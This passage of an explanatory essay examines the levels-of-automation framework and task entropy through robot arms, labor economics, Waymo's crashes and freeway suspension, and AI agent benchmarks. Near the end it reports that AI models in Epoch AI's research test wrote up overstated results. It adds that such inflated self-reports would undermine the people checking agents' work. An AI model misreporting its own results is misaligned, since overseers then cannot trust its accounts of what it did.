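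Sheridan later took a more modest position. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes contributors to a journal's special issue on the levels. Sheridan wrote that a science of allocating functions "may be an unachievable objective" and that designing large systems would remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. Two other contributors thought that research based on levels was approaching a crisis. In their commentary, Jamieson and Skraaning recall a complaint from 1985 that methods of allocating functions assumed a large stock of data on human performance, which designers could adjust to fit each new system.

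If Sheridan is right, the horizontal axis can still roughly describe how work is divided, but a designer cannot use it to decide where on the axis a new system should go.

### When failure is acceptable

According to Abbink and colleagues, full automation requires highly predictable surroundings and acceptable consequences of failure. A conveyor belt meets both conditions. Sheridan and Verplank's diagram includes only predictability.

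The second condition can sometimes make up for the first. A robot vacuum cleaner works alone in rooms that its designers never saw, among chairs that people keep moving. It can do so largely because bumping into a chair does no harm. On the diagram it looks more advanced than a factory robot because it does less predictable work with as little help, but its position there is partly due to how little harm its mistakes do.

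An invented example shows how much the cost of a mistake can matter. One machine sorts returned library books into four bins, and another does the same with returned medicines. In both cases the four kinds are equally common, so the entropy is 2 bits. Both machines missort 2 per cent of items. A person can check an item for $1 and will catch 90 per cent of the mistakes. A misplaced book costs $5 to put right, while a misplaced medicine causes $50,000 of harm on average.

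| Average cost per item | Machine alone | Machine with a person checking |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.02 × $5 = $0.10 | $1 + (0.002 × $5) = $1.01 |
| Medicines | 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000 | $1 + (0.002 × $50,000) = $101 |

The library should let its machine work alone, and the pharmacy should not. Checking pays for itself when

p × c × L > k

where p is the machine's error rate, c is the share of errors that the person catches, L is the cost of an error and k is the cost of a check. With these figures, the dividing line is an error that costs about $56. Entropy appears in the formula only indirectly, through its possible effect on p and c.

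The result depends heavily on c. Bainbridge argued that people who only watch a machine may become bad at catching its mistakes. If the checker caught only 10 per cent of them, checking would still save the pharmacy more than it cost, but the average cost per item would be $901. The pharmacy would then need a better machine or a different procedure, and moving along the axis would not help much.

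Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had allowed for this in 2000 when they advised restraint in automating dangerous decisions. O'Hara and Higgins likewise say that tasks with very serious consequences need human judgement, and they list these separately from tasks that are too difficult to automate.

van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, apply the idea to uncrewed naval boats. They showed two naval experts one design in which the operator chose among tasks that the computer proposed, and another in which the operator set goals and the computer did the rest. The experts preferred neither throughout. The researchers then combined the two designs and showed the result to two more experts. In the combined version, a boat carries out routine maneuvers by itself but needs approval for anything critical to safety or likely to escalate a conflict. The sea and the boat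 are the same in both cases, and the level depends on what a mistake would do.

Four experts are too few to show that the design works, and two descriptions of it conflict. In one, a boat takes a critical action only after a person approves it. In the other, the boat may go ahead when a visible countdown runs out. The first is level 5 on the ten-level scale and the second is level 6, where a busy operator's silence could allow an escalation.

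## Attempts to measure task entropy

A designer who wants automation to change with the task needs to know how unpredictable the task is. Sheridan and Verplank's diagram has no units for this, and most triggers in adaptive automation respond to the operator instead. Researchers have since measured several kinds of unpredictability, usually with Shannon's entropy formula. Each measurement covers only the possibilities the researchers listed, such as an operator's hand movements or the objects a robot might pick up. Sheridan and Verplank's axis is broader, covering how fully anyone can specify a task's requirements before the work begins.

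### Rules and judgement in one decision

In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Semi-Structured Decision Processes*, Kaliardos (1999) divided decisions into Structured parts, which people can reduce to well-defined rules, and Unstructured parts, which they cannot. A part counted as Structured if someone could write it as a conventional computer algorithm. For example, an autopilot moves an aircraft's controls according to rules, while the pilot decides what to command partly by judgement that nobody can fully spell out.

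The thesis offers no scale, but it separates the uncertainty of a task's result from the lack of a clear rule for producing it. The word "entropy" tends to blur the two. A coin flip is random but Structured, because the rule for producing the result is clear. Shannon's formula gives a fair coin the highest possible entropy for two outcomes, although a machine could easily flip one and act on either result. Conversely, if an editor accepts 99 manuscripts out of 100, the entropy of the decisions is only about 0.08 bits, yet nobody may be able to write down how the editor recognizes the one to reject.

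This distinction is closer than Shannon's formula to what "prespecified" means on the diagram, but it is hard to use as a measurement. It depends on how well people understand a decision, and two analysts may disagree. It also changes over time, because people who study a decision often find rules for parts of it that used to rely on judgement. The task would then move down the diagram toward the frontier even though the work had not changed. Sheridan instead described the frontier as rising toward unpredictable tasks.

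Kaliardos also saw limits to calculating with probabilities. Decision-makers often don't know all their options and the possible consequences, let alone how likely each consequence is. Rules can use only inputs that designers chose beforehand, so a new kind of information that appears during the work cannot affect the result. In 1999 he thought neural networks, which learn from examples, could take over some Unstructured parts, but only in special situations where suitable training data existed.

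### How erratically an operator steers

Also in 1999, a group that included Erwin Boer proposed estimating how hard car drivers were working from the movements of the steering wheel. Boer later extended the idea to other activities under the name "behavioral entropy". In 2004, Goodrich, Boer and colleagues, in *Behavioral Entropy in Human-Robot Interaction*, applied it to people driving a robot with a joystick. The calculation has four steps:

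1. Predict the next joystick angle from the last three.
2. Find the difference between the prediction and the actual angle.
3. Sort these errors into nine bins by size and direction.
4. Apply Shannon's formula to the share of errors in each bin.

A skilled operator who can see what is coming makes small, smooth corrections, so most errors fall into the middle bin and the entropy is low. An overloaded operator reacts late and moves the joystick more sharply, which spreads the errors across more bins.

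In one test, four people drove a robot around a floor of a university building with one hand while answering arithmetic problems with the other. They did this both when steering the robot directly and when sharing control with it. Average entropy was 0.70 with direct control and 0.46 with shared control, and people attempted 7.3 problems a minute with direct control and 12.0 with shared control. In a simulated version with seven people, entropy was 0.68 with direct control and 0.41 with shared control. Every participant had lower entropy with shared control. Researchers cannot use these values to compare participants, because the bins came from a single operator's driving and each person's normal steering differs slightly.

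The job was the same in both conditions, so its task entropy did not change. Behavioral entropy fell because the robot was doing more of the driving. Goodrich and colleagues wanted to estimate workload, and their results suit that purpose. But a designer who mistook behavioral entropy for task entropy would conclude that automating more of a job makes the job itself more predictable.

The display also affects measured entropy. When 32 people steered a simulated robot through mazes, their entropy was higher when the video, laser and sonar readings appeared side by side than when they were combined in one picture. They also had more than twice as many collisions with the side-by-side display.

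In *Fessonia*, Chatzithanos, Nikolaou and colleagues (2021) had three people drive a simulated robot back and forth along the same route, and calculated their behavioral entropy every 2.5 seconds as they drove, from speed and turning commands. On a scale from 0 to 1, average entropy was 0.15 when they only drove, 0.21 when the robot's top speed was doubled, 0.35 when they counted backwards in threes while driving, and 0.45 when they had to press buttons on request. It is unclear whether tiredness would have exaggerated these differences or hidden them, because the paper describes the extra tasks as running from hardest to easiest in one place and as increasing in difficulty in another.

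The program also updates its baseline as an operator's steering becomes smoother, so the same joystick movements can produce a different entropy later in the session. Without the update, a practised operator could be overloaded and still get a low score, because the errors would be small by a beginner's standard. A very low score is also ambiguous, because an operator who holds the joystick still is perfectly predictable and scores zero, whether the robot is on course or the operator has stopped paying attention.

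### Comparing human, cyborg and robot workers

Fox and Kotelba tried to include the work itself. They compared robots with unaided people and with "cyborgs", people who use implanted or constantly worn technology such as a powered exoskeleton. They divided the uncertainty of physical work, which they called situated entropy, into three parts:

H = H(X) + H(Y|X) + H(Z|X,Y)

X stands for getting into position, Y for performing the task and Z for perfecting the method or the result. The vertical bar means "given", so H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about how a worker will perform the task once in position. An engineer can reduce this uncertainty by designing parts that fit together in only one way.

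One model combines the physical and mental effort of a job into one total. It assumes that the energy needed to process information grows with the square of the entropy. Under this model, the best workers for a job are those with the lowest total.

The best worker differs across the three examples. On a slippery farm slope, people do best because they have been falling over and getting up since childhood, while a robot needs many movements to right itself. For making clothes, robots look most promising. One method is to soak the cloth in a liquid plastic that stiffens it for sewing and washes out afterwards, which lowers the task's entropy without requiring a more capable robot. For fitting a one-off reception desk against an irregular wall, the best worker is a person with an exoskeleton and a display of relevant information. A robot in that situation should stop and call for help.

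Fox and Kotelba argued these cases in words, without calculating any entropies. The results of such a calculation would depend on the units used, because the model treats positions and movements as continuous quantities and replaces the sum in Shannon's formula with an integral. For example, if a worker is equally likely to drill a hole anywhere along a half-metre strip, the integral gives −1 bit in metres and about 5.6 bits in centimetres. Squared, these become 1 and about 32. Rounding every position to the nearest millimetre would avoid the problem, but the answer would then depend on the rounding interval chosen.

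The three parts cannot strictly be added together either. For Z, the model uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can compare an old mix of jobs with a new one but here measures how far a worker's ideas about the cause of a result are from the truth. That may be worth knowing, but it is not an entropy, which the equation requires.

The measure also depends on who does the work. The positioning part reflects how surprising a place is to a particular worker, so the same slope has one entropy for a farmer and another for a robot. This makes sense when choosing between the two, but on Sheridan and Verplank's diagram a task has the same height whoever does it.

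### Entropy and working time

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy to estimate how much human work AI can replace. It cites Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report as an early work that treated automation as a matter of degree. Its model covers computer vision, in which software sorts images into categories. In the model, "task entropy" is the uncertainty about an image's correct category before anyone has looked at it.

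To connect entropy with labor, they relied on the Hick–Hyman law, named after two psychologists who published their experiments in 1952 and 1953. The law holds that the time people take to choose among alternatives rises in a straight line with entropy:

T = a + bH

Here b is the extra time for each bit. If the alternatives are equally likely, doubling their number adds one bit, so going from four to eight adds as much time as going from two to four. The constant a is the time taken by everything that does not depend on the number of alternatives, such as noticing a signal and moving a finger.

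Li and colleagues go a step further and assume that working time is proportional to the uncertainty a worker has to remove. The AI removes some of it, and a person removes the rest until the error rate is as low as it normally is for human workers. The share of labor saved is then

r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_required)

where H_AI is the uncertainty left after the AI's answer and H_required is the amount that is acceptable in the finished work. If the AI does well enough alone, r is 1 and the task is fully automated.

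Suppose a radiologist has to choose among eight equally likely diagnoses, and software reliably narrows them to two. The uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 1. If the final diagnosis must be certain, the software saves two-thirds of the work under the economic model. But if each scan takes 60 seconds to open and examine, plus 20 seconds for each bit, the software cuts the time from 120 seconds to 80, a saving of only one-third. The Hick–Hyman law accounts for the fixed 60 seconds, but the economic model does not.

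The researchers trained image-recognition models in 80 different set-ups and fitted a curve to the results. The curve implies that a small training effort would replace 80 per cent of the labor in a task with two equally likely categories (1 bit), but 35 per cent in one with 500 categories (about 9 bits). With a larger model, more data and longer training, the figures rise to 91 and 75 per cent. The lower figures for the less predictable task agree with the frontier's downward slope, and the rise in both figures agrees with its upward movement as machines improve.

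Accuracy becomes disproportionately expensive as it approaches perfection, so a firm may save money by stopping early and keeping people for the remainder. Li and colleagues estimated how often this would happen for 420 tasks in the United States. The table shows the share of pay for automatable vision work that would be worth replacing:

| Who shares an AI system | Partial automation | Full automation | Total |
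|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the firm | 8.4% | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| The whole economy | 3.8% | 95.8% | 99.6% |

They conclude that partial automation often lasts and is not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this for firms that build their own systems, but suggest the opposite for systems that everyone can share. The tasks have the same entropy in both rows. Full automation becomes worthwhile because more users split the development cost, which the diagram does not show.

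The model holds wages, output and the set of tasks fixed. It also treats people and AI as perfect substitutes, assuming that a person can take over exactly where the software stops, without re-examining the image or being misled by a wrong suggestion. However, the paper cites a field experiment in which AI predictions did not always make radiologists more accurate. The evidence for the Hick–Hyman law comes from quick choices in a laboratory. The researchers also cite studies of reading and of decisions between two options, but these tasks are still very different from a day of skilled work.

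One of their examples shows how much entropy depends on the probabilities. A truck driver's inspection involves about 20 checks, each with two possible answers. If the checks are independent and both answers are equally likely, the entropy is 20 bits. If each part is faulty only once in 100 inspections, it is about 1.6 bits. Under the proportional rule, the inspection should take less than a tenth as long in the second case, but the driver still has to look at all 20 parts.

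### Adjusting a robot arm by entropy

Entropy can also be used to control a machine while it works. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that takes more control as its program's estimate of what the operator wants becomes more certain. The operator steers with a game controller while an eye tracker follows their gaze across the screen.

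The program starts with a list of objects the operator might want and gives each the same probability, which the researchers call its belief in that goal. It then raises the belief in objects that fit the operator's gaze and the direction of movement, and lowers the others. From these beliefs it calculates the entropy H and divides by the highest value possible for n goals:

Ĥ = H / log n

The result, normalized entropy, is 1 when all the goals are equally likely and 0 when the program is certain. It sets the balance between two aims. Leaving aside the arm's orientation, the program looks for movements that make the following sum small:

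Ĥ × (squared distance from where the operator is steering) + (1 − Ĥ) × (squared distance from each goal, weighted by belief)

With three possible goals, two sets of beliefs give these values:

| Beliefs | H | Ĥ | Weight on the program's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.92 bits | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.57 bits | 0.99 | 0.01 |

In the second case one object is slightly ahead, but the operator keeps almost all the control. Even at 80 per cent belief in one object, the operator's steering outweighs the program's goals. Control shifts gradually in both directions, which avoids the sudden handovers that confuse people.

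Twenty people tested the method by picking items out of a container, with six possible goals. They also used two existing methods based on distance. One weighs the distances to all the possible objects. The other leaves the steering to the operator until the arm comes within a set distance of a target, which must be given to the program in advance.

| Average | Entropy | Set distance from a known target | Distances to all objects |
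|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | 4.4 seconds | 11.2 seconds | 24.7 seconds |
| Distance the arm traveled | 0.47 metres | 0.84 metres | 2.37 metres |
| Total joystick input | 19.7 | 49.8 | 108.1 |
| Feeling of control, out of 7 | 5.65 | 5.80 | 3.10 |

All the differences in time, distance and joystick input were statistically significant. In the questionnaires, participants rated the entropy and known-target methods about equally, and both better than the third method on most questions. They did not feel they had lost control to the entropy method, although its average level of autonomy was 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 for the known-target method.

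The trial supports the system as a whole more than it supports its use of entropy. The new method could help from early in the movement, while the known-target method had to wait until the arm was close. A simpler rule, such as giving the program more control as its strongest belief rises, might have done as well, but Genua and colleagues did not test one. They also did not test the system without eye tracking, though they plan to. They had to choose settings for the slowest method because its designers had not published any.

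Sheridan and Verplank would probably have placed this task near the bottom of their diagram, because the experimenters specified it completely by telling participants which three items to pick up and in what order. The program did not have those instructions, so it began with the highest possible entropy. With them, the entropy would have been zero from the start. The number measures the program's remaining uncertainty about the operator, which is useful for sharing control but can be high even when the task itself is entirely predictable.

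### Incomplete lists and misplaced confidence

Genua and colleagues normalize entropy to make it independent of the number of goals, but the result still depends on how many goals are listed. With beliefs of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 across three objects, the entropy is 0.92 bits. Adding three objects that the program has already ruled out leaves the entropy unchanged but raises its maximum from log₂ 3 to log₂ 6. Normalized entropy therefore falls from 0.58 to 0.36, and the weight on the program's goals rises from 0.42 to 0.64, which gives the machine more control.

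Listing the possibilities also requires judgement when they are less obvious than objects in a container. For the economic model, the language model GPT-4o estimated how many subtasks and categories each job involved, and five researchers checked its estimates. These choices affect the results because entropy depends on how finely one divides the work.

A program can also assign a high probability to the wrong object. Probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give the same entropy whether the operator wants the first object or the third, so the arm gets the same weight even when it moves toward the wrong one. Cross-entropy, which Li and colleagues use for H_AI, distinguishes the two cases, at 0.32 bits if the first object is correct and 3.32 bits if the third is. But calculating it requires the right answer, which is available when researchers test a model but not when a robot is working. The robot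 arm's program can recover only if the operator's later movements and gaze change its probabilities.

Requirements that nobody listed, which Shannon's formula leaves out, can also cause errors in the arm's program. Suppose an operator wants to push a box aside to see what is behind it, but the program's list contains only objects to pick up. The operator looks at the box and steers toward it, just as they would to pick it up. The program assigns a higher probability to that goal, the entropy falls, and the machine takes more control, even though its designers did not anticipate the task.

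Adding "none of these" to the list would help only if the program treated it differently from the other entries. Shannon's formula gives a strong belief in "none of these" the same low entropy as a strong belief in the box. Under the usual rule, the program would then take more control, when it should hand the arm back. Designers would have to write a separate instruction for that case and decide what evidence should count toward "none of these".

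## What driverless cars and AI agents show about the diagram

The robot arm that Genua and colleagues tested could choose only among the objects on its list. A machine that learns from examples doesn't need a list of every case. Engineers might give it many traffic scenes with the right response to each, while a training program adjusts the numbers inside the system until its responses are close to the right ones. The trained system can respond to a street that was not in its examples, which raises the frontier on Sheridan and Verplank's diagram.

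Learning also changes how machines fail. A conventional program may stop when it has no rule for a situation, but a learned system produces an output for almost any input. It may therefore keep operating in conditions unlike its training without any sign that something is wrong.

### Learned systems under changed conditions

Training reduces a system's average error on its examples. If p(x) is the share of the examples that come from condition x, and L(x) is the average error in that condition, training pushes down the sum

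Σ p(x) L(x)

When the system is at work, its average error is instead

Σ q(x) L(x)

where q(x) is the share of the work done in condition x. If a condition never appears in the examples, its p(x) is zero, and even a huge error there adds nothing to the first sum. The system may still do well if the new condition is similar enough to familiar ones, but engineers have to test it to find out.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on models that control a simulated robot arm using camera pictures and a written instruction. The test varied the layout of the objects, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the noise in the sensors. Modest changes to factors such as the camera's viewpoint or the starting position cut the success rate from 95 per cent to below 30 per cent. Changes in wording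 made little difference, but further tests showed that this was because the models tended to ignore the instruction altogether.

Suppose the arm succeeds in 95 per cent of jobs when the camera is in its usual position and 30 per cent when it is shifted. If the camera is shifted in 5 per cent of jobs, the arm succeeds in about 92 per cent overall. If it is shifted in half of them, the arm succeeds in 62.5 per cent with the same software. Patriot failed because of the same mismatch between a machine's assumptions and the conditions it works in, but the arm's assumptions are harder to find because nobody wrote them down.

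In 1979, Brooks and Sheridan's nut-removal program could already handle a new starting position, but it could only remove nuts. Engineers can make a robot arm with a learned controller more reliable by training it with many camera positions, but they still have to foresee that the camera might move. They use that foresight to choose training examples rather than to write rules.

### Narrowing the conditions or widening the ability

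Driverless cars depend heavily on learned software. Their makers can reach high automation either by limiting where and when the car drives or by making it able to handle more situations.

J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving published by the engineering association SAE International, calls these limits the operational design domain. The domain is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as particular roads, speeds, weather and times of day. On the standard's scale of 0 to 5, a level 4 system does all the driving and deals with its own failures, but only inside its domain. A level 5 system can drive wherever a human driver reasonably could.

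A shuttle that drives slowly along one fenced road in dry weather can be at level 4, and so can a taxi that drives all over a city. Both are at the right-hand edge of the diagram, but the shuttle is much lower. Its makers reached the edge by choosing a predictable task. A level 5 car would be the perfect robot for driving.

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, used both methods in the spring of 2026. On 20 April, one of its empty cars came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be impassable, and the car slowed down but kept going. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo barred its cars that same day from times and places with a higher risk of floods on faster roads, using weather controls and map changes. This made the cars less likely to meet floodwater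 but no better at judging it.

That spring, Waymo cars also drove into construction zones on freeways. Waymo first restricted freeway driving and then changed the software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down if it might be in one. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June, four weeks after the incident that led to the second restriction.

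Narrowing the task took effect within a day because it required no new ability. It also reduces service, and it works only if someone can tell where the limits are. A rule against driving near likely floods depends on a weather forecast, which wouldn't predict a street flooded by a burst water main.

Counting driverless trips does not distinguish the two methods. On the diagram, narrowing moves the task down below the frontier. Widening moves the frontier up, and it is the only one of the two that advances what machines can do.

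### Waymo's injury-crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
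| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the same distance. Waymo's cars had about 180, or 841 fewer, counting crashes regardless of fault.

The human figures come from police records. Waymo raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and it gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74 per cent lower.

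The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06, over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports the institute's figures by city as reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent in San Francisco. But Waymo's own injury figures show the largest reduction in San Francisco, at 90 per cent.

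The size of Waymo's safety advantage depends heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. In Waymo's data, its cars have similar injury-crash rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles, 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. The finding that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers is well supported overall, though the size of the difference in any one city is less certain.

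The types of crash matter more for the diagram. At intersections, where a driver has to deal with many people doing different things, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. Intersections are thus among the machine's largest gains, which would be surprising if people always had the advantage in unpredictable work. Part of the explanation may be that busy intersections are unpredictable from moment to moment but very common. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week often encounters drivers running red lights, so its engineers have plenty of examples to learn from.

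### The freeway suspension

Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that a year later the company allowed freeway driving in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) quotes the journalist Andrew Hawkins, who recalls that the industry had long "assumed freeways would be the easy part". Freeways have no jaywalkers and no left turns across oncoming traffic.

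The trouble came from construction:

| Date in 2026 | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Phoenix | In six incidents, cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes |
| 5 November | Route 101 near Burlingame, California | Three cars entered an active construction closure |

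Waymo told the regulator that in the May incidents its software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding some other hazard, or both. The second would be a mistake in choosing between conflicting objectives, which a car could make even if it perceived everything correctly. Sheridan suggested in 1988 that such choices might be the last reason to keep human operators.

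Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, once its cars had started receiving the new software. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that passenger rides returned gradually from late July. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) intervened after the November closure incident and another in which a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

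On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation and testing on California's freeways. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED that the operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The restriction, which the DMV imposed by changing Waymo's permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), will remain until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. The order covers only California, but Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere while continuing to carry passengers on city streets.

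In effect, California narrowed Waymo's operational design domain. Under the state's DMV rules, a company may not deploy driverless cars on public roads until the department approves its application.

The diagram helps explain why an apparently easy road caused so much trouble. Ordinary freeway traffic is more predictable than city traffic, so a freeway has low task entropy on average. A closure changes how the lanes are used, and a car at freeway speed has less time to interpret the change. Construction is rare, so it adds little to the average, but it matters a great deal when it occurs.

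Yet the closures in Phoenix were planned and road crews knew where they would be, so the uncertainty came from the car's lack of information rather than from the road. Along with the new software, Waymo introduced better ways of identifying planned construction beforehand. That lowers the task's entropy for the car, as a fixture does for a factory robot.

### How the record and the suspension can both be true

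Waymo compared its crash rates with those of human drivers only on roads other than freeways, because it had too few freeway miles for a reliable comparison. A record of safe driving on city streets is weak evidence about how safely the cars would handle freeway construction zones, just as an arm's success with one camera position was weak evidence about how it would do with another.

A freeway comparison requires a lot of driving. If a fleet drives n million miles without a serious crash, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that its true rate is below about 3/n serious crashes per million miles. The human rate on city streets is 0.21, so the fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that its rate is lower. It would need more on a road where people crash less often.

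The two findings also cover different events. Waymo told Sataua that the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not have appeared in a count of injury crashes even if it had included freeways. A car that drives through a row of cones endangers the workers behind them even if it hits nobody. Inside Global Tech notes that the state's rules allow the DMV to revoke a permit if driverless operation poses an "imminent hazard", so the DMV does not have to wait for someone to be hurt.

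Even if the crash figures had covered every road, an average could hide a dangerous condition. Suppose that one mile in every thousand is through construction, and that Waymo's injury-crash rate there is ten times the human average. With the rates from Waymo's table, its overall figure would be

(0.999 × 0.67) + (0.001 × 37.7) ≈ 0.71 per million miles

That is still 81 per cent below the human rate, compared with 82 per cent without the construction zones. The construction numbers are invented, but they show that a system can have a very good average and still perform very badly in a rare setting.

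A fleet's mistakes also tend to come in groups. Seven cars entered closed lanes on the same day in May. If one person misreads a line of cones, the next driver may well read it correctly, but cars with the same software are likely to repeat one another's errors. Shared software also means a good repair can spread quickly. Waymo had updated every driverless car by 29 June. Since cars entered another closure in November, either the update did not work well enough on the closures it was meant for, or the new closure differed in some way that mattered.

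Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so miles recorded by earlier versions may be of little use in judging the present one. The current cars could be better or worse than that record.

### Freelance projects and a new training method

A driverless car does much the same task on every trip. AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps with software tools, are a broader test of the advancing frontier because people can assign them many kinds of work.

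Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Evaluators then judge whether it is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 passed on 41.3 per cent at a high effort setting. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 per cent.

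Since an agent has to do the whole project, the index measures the right-hand end of the frontier. Unlike a car company's changing service area, it also meets the requirement that the task stay the same while the machines change. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in 13 months is therefore unusually direct evidence that the frontier has moved up quickly.

The projects are not at the top of the diagram, however, because the brief states the goal, the files supply the materials, and a professional has already shown that the job can be done. The agent still has to decide which tools to use, in what order, and what to do when the first attempt looks wrong. The projects also leave out conversation with the client. A freelancer often learns halfway through that the client wanted something else, and the index does not test how an agent would cope with that.

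In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave models a more open-ended task. They had to invent a method of training AI that would be as good as a recent human method they had not seen. The goal was clear, and the models could test ideas by running experiments, but the instructions could not describe a method that had yet to be invented. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

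Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method. Inventing a method is a less open task for a worker who knows the answer, because the work is then partly carrying it out. Epoch AI's test therefore cannot separate the effect of the newer models' greater ability from that of their greater knowledge.

The scores on the two tests are not directly comparable because one is a share of projects, the other is a share of an improvement, and the tests used different models. The human standards also differ. A freelance project requires work as good as one professional's, while Epoch AI's standard was a method that people had singled out because it worked. Most human researchers trying to invent a training method would probably fall short of that standard too. The results fit a frontier that is lower for more open work, but they come from one invention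 task and do not establish that machines cannot invent.

### The perfect robot or a changing remainder

This evidence could mean that the frontier is approaching the perfect robot. Agents went from failing almost every freelance project to passing two in five in little more than a year. Waymo's cars outperform people at intersections, and learned systems can take on work that nobody knows how to write rules for. If so, failures such as those in construction zones would be temporary, since engineers can use each one as new training data.

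On the other reading, people keep a remainder of the work, but its contents change. Suppose that a firm gives agents 100 projects, each of which would take a person one day. Someone needs a tenth of a day to check each result and redoes the failures from the beginning:

| Projects the agent does well | Days of checking | Days of redoing | Total human days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 10 | 97.5 | 107.5 |
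| 41.3% | 10 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
| 95% | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The agent would waste time at the success rate of October 2025, but save nearly a third at the rate of November 2026. At 95 per cent it would save far more, but two-thirds of the remaining human work would be checking. The people checking would rarely make anything themselves, so they could lose the skill they need to judge the results, as Bainbridge warned. They also couldn't rely on the agent's reports of its own work if those were as inflated as the ones in Epoch AI's test.

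A Waymo driverless taxi can already request more information from a person working remotely when it meets a confusing or unusual situation. Waymo still considers its cars autonomous, but Reimer calls them "highly automated" with "a lot of human components behind the scenes". On the diagram, a car that sometimes needs such help is slightly to the left of the edge, whatever it is called. After the construction incidents, Waymo made more remote help available to cars that end up in construction zones. This is consistent with the 1978 forecast that more capable computers would increase the need for interaction with people.

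The readings are compatible for now, because the remainder can change and shrink at the same time, but they differ on whether it will eventually disappear. For cars, a useful measure would be the number of requests for help per million miles on the same roads in the same weather. If requests fell toward zero there and stayed low as the cars moved to new places, that would support the first reading. If requests fell on familiar roads but rose again with each expansion, people would still be handling whatever the cars had not yet learned.

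Even a score of 100 per cent on the Remote Labor Index would show only that AI agents can do a wide range of work once someone has written the brief. It would take a different test to show whether they can decide what to ask for, and notice partway through that the brief was wrong.
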